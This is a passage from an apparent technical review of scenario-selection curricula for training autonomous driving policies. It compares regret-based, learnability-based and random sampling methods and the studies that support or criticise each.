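The schedule beat CAT by 2.6 points out of 100, but only about 0.3 of those points came from the collision terms. Most of the lead came from completing more runs and staying on the road. All these tests used recorded traffic, so they don't show how the policy would handle a hostile driver. CAT trains specifically for hostile drivers, so the comparison is somewhat one-sided.

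### The case for choosing at random

Some researchers doubt that these selection rules are worth the effort. The best-known critique is *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), which studied reinforcement learning in mazes and simulated robot navigation. It found that established methods meant to select scenarios with high regret in practice use estimates that correlate with the success rate instead. The learners therefore spent much of their time on tasks they had already mastered. In the navigation task, well-tuned random sampling was competitive with these methods.

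Rutherford and colleagues proposed drawing many random scenarios, running the policy several times in each, and training on those with the highest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate, alongside new random ones. This beat both random sampling and the regret-based methods in their tests. They object to poor estimates of regret, so their criticism would not apply to a method that used the true value.

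The driving results give the sceptics some support. In the AlignADV comparison, choosing scenarios by fixed difficulty measures or by past results worked no better than choosing them at random, and both methods led to slightly higher crash rates in adversarial traffic. A developer who had tried only those two methods could reasonably have concluded that selecting scenarios was pointless.

An experiment in *Lamarck's Driving School* suggests the opposite. Replacing the evolutionary search with random draws from the same pool lowered the score from 84.0 to 71.8. However, each figure comes from a single search, and 71.8 is well below the 78.6 that policies averaged after training on recorded traffic alone. About 84% of the scenarios in the pool were computer-generated variants. Random sampling may have done badly because the pool was poor, in which case a better pool might have helped as much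 as a better sampler.

The strongest later evidence for selecting scenarios comes from a large comparison by Koprulu and colleagues, in which their adaptive curriculum reached 99% success in much less time than uniform sampling. They used a fast simulator, where finding out which scenarios suit the policy takes little computation.

Measuring learnability in a detailed simulator takes many runs. Ten attempts at a scenario give an estimate of $p$ with a standard error of up to 0.16, and testing 1,000 scenarios this way takes 10,000 runs, or about a week at one minute per run. Bayesian optimisation might reduce the number of runs by predicting $p$ from similar scenarios, and Winkelmann and colleagues' boundary function already favours scenarios where success and failure look equally likely.

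But that function can be high either because the policy succeeds about half the time or because the model has too little data to predict the outcome. The second happened in the earlier cut-in search, where the function peaked at a gap of 17 m, which the car always passes. A developer would need repeated runs near each promising scenario to tell the two cases apart. None of the driving studies described here has trained a policy on scenarios chosen this way.
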